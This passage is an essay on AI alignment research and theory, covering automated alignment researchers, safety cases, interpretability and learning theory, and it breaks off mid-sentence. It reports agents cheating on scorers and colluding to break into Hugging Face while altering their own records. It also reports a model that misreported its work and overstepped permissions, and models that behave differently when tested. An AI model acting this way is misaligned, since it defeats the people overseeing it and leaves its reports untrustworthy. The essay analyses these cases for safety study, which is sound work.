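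Neither man claimed to have a finished method. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that aligns an AGI either, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano thought that working on MIRI's problems was mostly a way of "procrastinating on the key difficulties", because a system built on MIRI's theories would still face those difficulties. Eight years later, developers have much more experience of training systems this way, and some of it bears on the dispute.

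### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

The most encouraging recent result comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training examples.

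Three to five public tests measured each fault. If a model's original score on a test was *b* and its new score was *s*, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed this share of the gap:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes three-quarters of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so an agent gained little by improving on some tests and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

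Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. All ten faults also improved on a test the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for six experienced safety researchers. But Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

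In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is only limited evidence that an AI nearly as capable as the one in training can help to guide it, because people had already specified the ten faults and the early version had received some alignment training.

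The agents needed very little understanding of why their methods worked. Most of them refined methods from the research literature, and 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. They did need a good way to measure each fault. When they optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Lack of understanding is the main limit here, because people can't measure a failure they haven't foreseen.

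How the agents were run also mattered, because some of them cheated. A monitor found cheating, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents' written reasoning still tended to reveal it, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

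### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began as a routine OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

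Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Both found that the agents misunderstood the scoring. Most already had an answer the scorer would have accepted, so the attack did not raise their scores.

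There is a lot of evidence of poor operating practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on this test. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer.

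OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert on activity from more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates the system's ability, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. But even much weaker monitoring might have given people enough time to stop the test.

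Better practice would not have explained why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Researchers have known for years that systems exploit badly designed rewards, so OpenAI might have prevented some of the cheating with what it already knew. The cooperation between agents with separate tasks was more surprising. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, but only worked this out afterwards. A theory of learning that predicted such side effects would have helped beforehand. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others expressed doubts and then went ahead.

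CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. This seems right. Good practice would probably have prevented the break-in, much as inspections prevented boiler explosions while people still disputed their cause, but it would have left the company with a model inclined to do the same elsewhere. The comparison with boilers is also limited because METR found that some agents had altered small parts of their own records, so monitoring may become less dependable as models become more capable.

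METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the earlier training was outside the scope of their investigation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI seemed to have made progress with GPT-6 Astra, which never exceeded its authority in the company's new test. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the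 October release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

Operating practice worked well in this case, because OpenAI tested the model, found the problem and cancelled the release. But understanding was missing, since Jain described what the model did wrong without explaining why its training had made it worse than its predecessor. Developers who can't predict such a reversal have to test every new model thoroughly and rely on the tests to reveal it.

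In a separate incident in September, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. The new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had become much faster at catching this sort of behaviour but had not trained it away. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training and surrounds them with several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all.

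### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want stronger assurance than tests can give, but don't think it has to come from a theory of intelligence. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI will act in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof. In a typical version, the verifier would have to establish that

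P(harm | *a*, *M*) ≤ ε

where *a* is what the AI proposes to do, *M* is the world model and ε is the largest risk that people will accept.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for an electricity grid. Engineers supply equations for how the grid responds and limits on voltage and frequency, and the AI must supply a proof that the controller keeps the grid within those limits. Engineers can then check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one, so nobody needs to understand how the AI found the controller or trust its intentions. This approach therefore requires a theory of the AI's environment instead of a theory of intelligence.

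The guarantee is only as good as the model and the definition of safety, so Goertzel's doubts from 2010 still apply. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has comparable equations for how a conversation will affect a lonely person, or an exact definition of harm that covers such effects. Dalrymple and his co-authors allow for uncertain models and for guarantees weaker than a full proof, which makes the approach more practical but less certain. It looks most promising for narrow tasks in well-understood systems, and much less so for a general assistant.

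### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed instead to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. This Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that uses them to answer questions. It would treat what people write as evidence about the world and about the writers, instead of learning to imitate it.

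Such a system could guard a less trustworthy agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over every theory *T* that fits the data *D*:

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(harm | *a*, *T*)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while its rival has a probability of 10 per cent and implies a 20 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 per cent. If people had set the limit at 1 per cent, the guard would block the action, although the risk under the likelier theory is below that limit.

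This design avoids rewarding a system for pleasing people, which causes much of the trouble with human feedback. It also relies on a theory of good prediction close to the one behind AIXI, but leaves out AIXI's pursuit of reward. Real computers can only approximate the average, so developers would have to train a network to do it. They would then face the familiar problem of telling whether the network had learned to give honest probabilities or only answers that look right in training. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers.

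### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to safety-critical industries and say the debate over applying it to advanced AI is only just beginning. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called this ideal an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

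OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the recommendations, including removing rewards for cheating, keeping records that agents can't alter and pausing a run automatically when a serious alert arrives. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders that score the model. If the graders punished suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to conceal its reasoning while behaving as before. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

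A safety case doesn't need a theory of intelligence, but it does need a reason to believe that good behaviour will continue. A model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, developers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. That may be good enough for spelling mistakes, but over a million uses it still allows up to a thousand failures, which would be far too many if each could be a break-in.

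The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level at which work must stop. Containment gives a safety case some protection if the model does behave differently during tests, provided that it cannot also defeat the containment.

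## Seeking understanding after the system is built

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a leading machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy. Alchemists made useful discoveries by trial and error without knowing why their methods worked, and Rahimi thought the same was true of people building neural networks. Synced (2017) reported that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, objected strongly to the remark.

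One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works extremely well. Its inventors said this was because it keeps the distribution of those signals from shifting as the network learns. But Jacob Steinhardt points out that this explanation may be wrong, and that other researchers repeated it as fact. He admits that he has also presented speculation as explanation.

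LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, replied that engineering has almost always come before theory. Besides steam engines and aeroplanes, he cited the telescope, which came before optics, and radio, which came before information theory. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

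In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and said the real problem was teaching. Newcomers saw whole models that worked as if by magic, and he wanted simple experiments and theorems to explain the parts. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht added that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and that they didn't want innovation to slow down.

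They also corrected one of their own examples. A network had stopped training after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile training is. The training method divides by 1 − βᵗ after *t* steps, where β is normally 0.999. The new software rounded β to 1, so it divided by zero, which is an ordinary bug. Their other examples were still valid, such as one in which adding the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different result.

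Both men wanted engineers to keep building, and they disagreed mainly about how urgent the explanations were. Neither discussed whether some systems would be too dangerous to build before anyone could explain them. LeCun's history is a good defence of building first when people can survive the failures, but it doesn't show how long the theory will take to arrive. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key encryption gave it a theory. In that period, a government could go on using a broken cipher for years because the people who had broken it kept quiet, and people could likewise go on using an AI that hid its failures.

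### A network that adds on a circle

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing explanations one network at a time. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of their most complete successes, the reverse-engineering of a small network that does addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps round to 17.

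There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on the others, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by turning numbers into rotations:

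1. Place each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k* / 113 and *k* is a whole number. The network stores the point as cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*).
2. Combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a* + *b*, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is right.
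4. Do this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores and pick the highest.

Adding 113 to a number turns its point through *k* full circles, back to the same place, so the wrapping needs no separate step.

The network needs several values of *k* because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, for example, the right answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 1, and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. But with *k* = 35, 25 scores −0.990. If all five values count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

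The evidence for this account is unusually good. The weights that encode the incoming numbers significantly use only 6 of 56 possible frequencies (values of *k*), and the rest of the network relies on 5 of those. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by changing the network. When they deleted everything in its output except the five frequencies, its error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were slightly harmful. When they removed the ten signals that carry a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the error rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is more than the ln 113, or about 4.73, that a network would get by guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

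Once the researchers knew the method, they could track its development by measuring how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the rotation method, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Then it dropped the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero, caused the network to drop them, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. The jump did not happen without weight decay or something similar.

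If dangerous abilities develop in this way, developers might be able to see them forming before any test reveals them. But Nanda and colleagues could measure progress towards the rotation method only because they had already found it in the finished network. They also could not predict when the jump would happen.

Later studies found related methods in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds pictures of numbers. Changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same sums, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these circuits share a single abstract method.

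Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be an exception. Networks learned it, but when researchers looked for waves, they found nearly every frequency and no readable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been looking for waves suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Ordering the numbers by their exponents makes the network's waves simple again.

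Researchers could interpret this network only because mathematicians had already worked out the right description of multiplication. Nobody has a comparable description of honesty, or of what it means for a system to want something. This suggests that interpretability may eventually need some of the concepts that agent foundations researchers are looking for.

### Large models and the split in interpretability

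Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. Researchers have since explained some individual abilities of large models. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and compares it with the line's width by rotating one curve against another. This mechanism is a little like the small network's arithmetic, but line breaking is one minor skill among a vast number. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the same model adds, said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

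Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, and they point out that it rests on unproven assumptions. Researchers usually assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity (a particular pattern of strong and weak signals), that a mechanism occupies a small part of the network, and that complicated behaviour is built from simpler pieces. They could check such assumptions against the whole computation in the network for modular addition, but in a large model they mostly have to rely on them. If an intention to deceive is not a single direction, for example, a detector that looks for a single direction may miss it.

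According to Simon and colleagues, the field has recently split. An ambitious camp wants a full scientific account of what networks compute, while a pragmatic camp mostly wants tools for particular problems. Nanda, whose study is a model for the ambitious camp, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that moved to the pragmatic one in 2025. One reason was a disappointing test of a popular method for separating a network's activity into individual concepts. The team used it to detect harmful requests of a kind that the detectors had not seen in training, and it did worse than a linear probe. A linear probe is just a weighted sum,

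score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

where the *h*'s measure activity at different points in the network and a short training run sets the *w*'s. It can pick out harmful requests without explaining anything about how the model handles them.

Researchers can also use a targeted tool to answer questions that ordinary tests can't. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This is progress on the problem of systems that behave well only when watched, and it didn't require a complete account of the model. But it worked only to the extent that the researchers had found the right patterns. The ambitious camp's best argument is that a tool built for a known problem will probably miss an unknown one, just as a test does. The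 pragmatic camp can reply that no one is close to a complete account of a frontier model, and that developers need to decide now which models to release.

### A physics of training

Developers need a theory of learning to predict what the next training run will produce, because explaining one trained network isn't enough. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. They think training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because the data are hidden. Researchers can record every weight and every change to it throughout training, which is far more than most scientists can observe. The theory would predict averages and other broad quantities, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

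They offer five lines of evidence. One is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. Take a network with two layers that only multiplies and adds its inputs. Under suitable starting conditions, it learns each pattern in the data separately. If σ is the strength of a pattern and *s* is how much of it the network has learned so far, then

d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(σ − *s*)

Learning is slow at first because *s* is small, then speeds up, and stops when *s* reaches σ. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn, so the network learns the main patterns first and the details later. More realistic networks also often learn simpler things first.

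Theorists also study infinitely wide networks, because the mathematics is easier. Depending on the size of its starting weights, such a network either hardly changes its internal signals during training or develops new ones suited to the data. Changing the scale of an ordinary network's output produces similar behaviors.

Another line of evidence is that some measurements follow simple laws. Scaling laws are the best known, but there is also a law about how sharply the error curves around the network's current weights. Suppose the error along one direction is λ*x*²/2, where *x* is the distance from the lowest point. A training step with learning rate η (the size of the adjustments) replaces *x* with

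(1 − ηλ) × *x*

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. With η at 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 21 the distance grows by 10 per cent a step. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there without causing training to fail. Part of the explanation for why it stays there is that overshooting also pushes the network towards flatter regions. Theorists can't yet explain in general why the curvature rises in the first place.

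Simon and colleagues also note that different networks often develop similar internal representations. For example, as language models improve, their representations become more like those of image models. If this is widespread, a theory of one network might apply to many others. But the evidence is mixed, because the measured similarity between two networks depends on how researchers compare them.

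### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The remaining evidence concerns training settings, where theory has already helped developers. Before training a large model, they have to choose a learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make training break down. Trying many values on a full-sized model would be extremely expensive. Developers would rather find the best value on a small model, but under the usual set-up the best value falls as models get wider.

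The main reason is a difference between random weights and trained ones. Imagine a unit that adds up signals from *n* others, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the total grows only like √*n*. But training moves each weight in a direction that helps, so the changes reinforce one another. If a step moves every weight by about η and the signals have a typical size of *h*, the unit's total changes by up to about

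η × *n* × *h*

When a developer widens the layer from 256 units to 4,096, the same learning rate can therefore change the total 16 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by 16 keeps the change the same.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for the different parts of a network. With these, a developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one, where it remains close to the best value. The theory strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. Researchers have extended it to deeper networks, but other ways of enlarging a model still need work.

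This is a prediction about a training run nobody has done yet, which is what a theory of learning is supposed to provide. But it predicts only which setting will train the model well, and two models with very different goals could have the same best learning rate.

Simon and colleagues admit that theory has little effect on most everyday practice. More than eight years after Rahimi's speech, they write that training and using large models remains "more alchemy than science".

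### Answers to the sceptics

The obvious objection is that people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems most worth explaining are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This answer is reasonable, but it gives little reason to expect a theory soon.

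Others object that the networks theorists can solve are far too simple to reveal much about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they expect theories of individual parts to be useful sooner, as the rules for learning rates already are. Rohin Shah's argument about levels applies here too. A rule about learning rates works because it concerns the training run directly, while a theory of what goals a model will have would need to build on many such results.

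Another objection is that equations about weights are too detailed to show how a model behaves, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues reply that people can study networks at three levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics, interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. They admit that learning mechanics can't answer questions about meaning on its own and needs interpretability to connect it to behaviour. To critics who want a theory of data instead, they reply that people need both.

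The most topical objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so there is no point in people trying. Simon and colleagues make three replies:

- Theory is already useful and will become more so as it develops.
- A breakthrough will probably come from people working with AI, not from an AI that suddenly solves the subject alone.
- People will need to oversee AI unless they trust it to police itself, and a theory they can follow would help them do that.

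The reply about working together is a forecast that may not hold for long. In Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers, people chose the ten faults and the measurements, but the agents found methods that matched or beat those of experienced researchers. The reply about oversight would still matter even if AI did all the research. If an AI produced a theory that implied its own training was safe, people who couldn't follow the theory would have to trust the AI. Ideally, they could at least check the theory's predictions against experiments.

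### Whether the understanding would come in time

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of learning to solve within the next decade. One is to predict the exponents in scaling laws, and another is to define exactly the features that networks learn. None of the ten is about predicting a model's goals. AI systems went from near zero to well over 50% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. If capabilities keep improving at anything like that rate, a full theory will probably come too late for the first dangerous systems, if there are any.

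Partial understanding could still come in time, as it did for boilers. A theory of learning that identified which features of training encourage deception would be very useful, even if it explained nothing else.

Steven Byrnes argues that the order of discoveries matters as much as their speed. He expects AGI to come from an algorithm like the one in the human cortex, not from language models. He thinks the cortex is mostly a general learning system, and that what people want depends heavily on innate drives, such as hunger and the wish for company, which come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants researchers to work out which drives would make an AGI kind or obedient before they discover exactly how the cortex learns.

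Dileep George, who researches how the cortex works, shares much of Byrnes's view of the brain but wants to find the learning algorithm. He thinks people will notice problems and adapt as AGI gradually develops. Byrnes replies that knowing more about the learning algorithm won't reveal how to give a machine good motives, because the algorithm works equally well in kind people and in sociopaths. He also doubts that people will have much time to adapt. A new algorithm would attract little attention while it performed worse than language models, and by the time it impressed people, most of the steps towards a dangerous AGI might already be done.

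"Understanding intelligence" can mean knowledge that makes a system more capable or knowledge that makes it safer, and Byrnes's distinction between the two is useful even to someone who doubts his picture of AGI. The order he recommends is clearest for a machine with separate parts for learning and for motives. But language models acquire their abilities and much of their character from the same text, and developers adjust both with the same methods, so knowledge of how training works could help with either.

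This is why some researchers worry that understanding will speed up dangerous AI. Wei Dai gave up decision theory partly for this reason. The rules for learning rates, for example, make large models cheaper to train well but don't directly improve safety. Both sides of the alchemy dispute also cared about speed. Rahimi wanted simple explanations so that more people could become as productive as LeCun, and Simon and colleagues include better performance for the same computation among the aims of their theory.

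The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers already make rapid progress by trial and error, so theory may not speed them up much, while safety researchers have fewer alternatives to it. The risk also depends on the kind of research. A better way to choose training settings helps every developer build a stronger model. Research that finds the patterns a model uses to recognise tests mainly helps the model's overseers, although a careless developer could use the same finding to train the model in a way that hides the patterns.

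Understanding may also become more urgent. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning because it takes little effort and requires no knowledge of what the network computes. Chen and colleagues caught most of their agents' cheating this way. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this continues, developers will have to depend more on the network's internal activity, which they can so far only partly interpret.

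## How researchers' commitments shape their views

Byrnes and George disagree about safety, although they largely agree about the brain. Other researchers who disagree about safety start from different ideas of what a mind is.

Suppose one researcher thinks intelligence has a compact core, the view Ngo called realism about rationality, and another thinks it is a large collection of learned skills. The first may expect AGI to arrive fairly suddenly, when some system acquires that core. The mistakes of weaker systems would then be a poor guide to those that matter, so she works on the mathematics of ideal agents and rarely sees a trained network misbehave. The second expects AGI to develop gradually and to fail in small ways first, so he trains and tests networks, and over the years he sees people catch and fix many faults. Both may weigh their evidence honestly and still disagree more over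 time, because they have chosen work that produces different evidence.

### Hidden assumptions in symbolic AI

From the 1950s to the 1980s, the leading approach to AI was to write programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a machine of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking the idea for years. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he compared AI to alchemy, and Rahimi made the same comparison about machine learning 52 years later.

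In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus identified four assumptions behind the field's optimism:

- The brain works like a digital computer, with something equivalent to on/off switches.
- The mind processes information according to formal rules.
- People can express all knowledge in formal terms.
- The world consists of separate facts that make sense independently of one another.

If the last two assumptions are true, a program without common sense lacks only facts, and people can fix it by typing in more. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project started doing this in 1984 and continued for decades. Someone who held these assumptions could attribute each failure to missing facts, and so had little reason to doubt the approach.

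Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly see what matters in a situation without consulting rules. A program with a million facts, he thought, would need a rule for picking out the relevant ones, another rule for when to apply that rule, and so on. He was largely right that common sense would defeat the symbolic approach, but his own commitments misled him too. He emphasised how badly chess programs played, but one beat him in 1967. He later argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared something like human needs and a human body. Language models have neither, and although Sutskever complains about how they generalise, they do it much better than Dreyfus's argument suggests.

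Philip Agre, a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, described the same kind of commitment in a 1997 account of how the field's vocabulary had shaped his own thinking. His main example was planning. A planning program gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps.

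In everyday speech, someone who makes breakfast has a plan in a loose sense. AI researchers defined the word more precisely, roughly as a structure of actions worked out in advance, and then used programs that build such structures to explain how people make breakfast. When the search for a plan took too long or the world changed halfway through, they tried to design better planners. Agre thought they should have asked whether people usually act by following such plans.

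His collaborator David Chapman proved in 1987 that no program can solve every planning problem written in a standard notation. The same year, the two presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi kept track of things by their current role, such as whichever bee was chasing the penguin, and reacted to them without making plans.

Agre's account is one person's recollection, but people in AI still shift between the technical and everyday meanings of words. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person wants, but in reinforcement learning it is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust weights. Anyone who confuses the two will wrongly infer that a system must want reward because it was trained on it.

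### Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers

In early 2022 Steinhardt wrote a series of blog posts about two approaches to AI safety, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing machine learning systems and work on problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. People who take the Philosophy approach think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. In the best known, by Nick Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

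Engineers and philosophers agree that AIs with the wrong objectives are a growing problem, but for different reasons. Engineers point to examples such as Facebook's recommendation system. Philosophers rely on arguments about what any capable system with a badly chosen goal would do, and they are more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's existence.

Both groups also worry about how systems behave in situations unlike their training. An engineer might work on self-driving cars that fail in unusual conditions. A philosopher might expect more data to fix those failures and worry instead about situations for which people could not supply training data even in principle. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers think Philosophy is confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers think most Engineering work at best does nothing for long-term safety.

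Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side. He changed his mind partly by thinking and talking with others, and partly by watching machine learning develop after he entered the field in 2011. Systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of ability just because developers made them larger. He compared this to uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together. An engineer who takes this record seriously should expect future systems to differ in kind from present ones, and so should treat present systems as an incomplete guide to them.

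Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, recommends using thought experiments alongside the two usual guides, current systems and human beings. Each can mislead in a different way. Current systems lack abilities that future ones will have, people have a body and an evolutionary history that no network shares, and thought experiments leave out most of the details. A researcher who uses all three therefore has a better chance of noticing a mistake. Steinhardt expected that some important failures would not appear in any existing system and might develop too quickly for people to wait until they appeared.

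His biggest disagreement with Philosophy was that he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could teach people a lot about future ones. The Hugging Face break-in supports both parts of his position, because the agents' cheating was a known kind of fault but their cooperation surprised OpenAI.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on prediction

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard alignment is in a series of online conversations, with Soares as moderator. At one point they got stuck on whether a theory that has made no successful advance predictions can justify confidence about AGI. The theory was expected utility, which says that a consistent agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

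EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), summed over every possible outcome *o*

where *U*(*o*) is how much the agent values the outcome. A 10 per cent chance of something worth 50 (and otherwise nothing) has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain gain of 4. Yudkowsky expects any sufficiently capable AI to choose in roughly this way, and therefore to steer the world towards whatever it values. If its values were wrong, people would be in its way.

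Ngo asked which novel predictions the theory had got right. He said deep theories tend to explain things in unexpected places, and that people have often overestimated how strongly existing data support an elegant idea. Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He said these predictions sound trivial only because everybody already knows they are true. He compared them to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which he said nobody finds impressive even though evolution explains it better than any rival theory.

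The rule for weighing evidence helps to separate their positions. If *T* is the theory, *R* a rival and *E* the evidence, then

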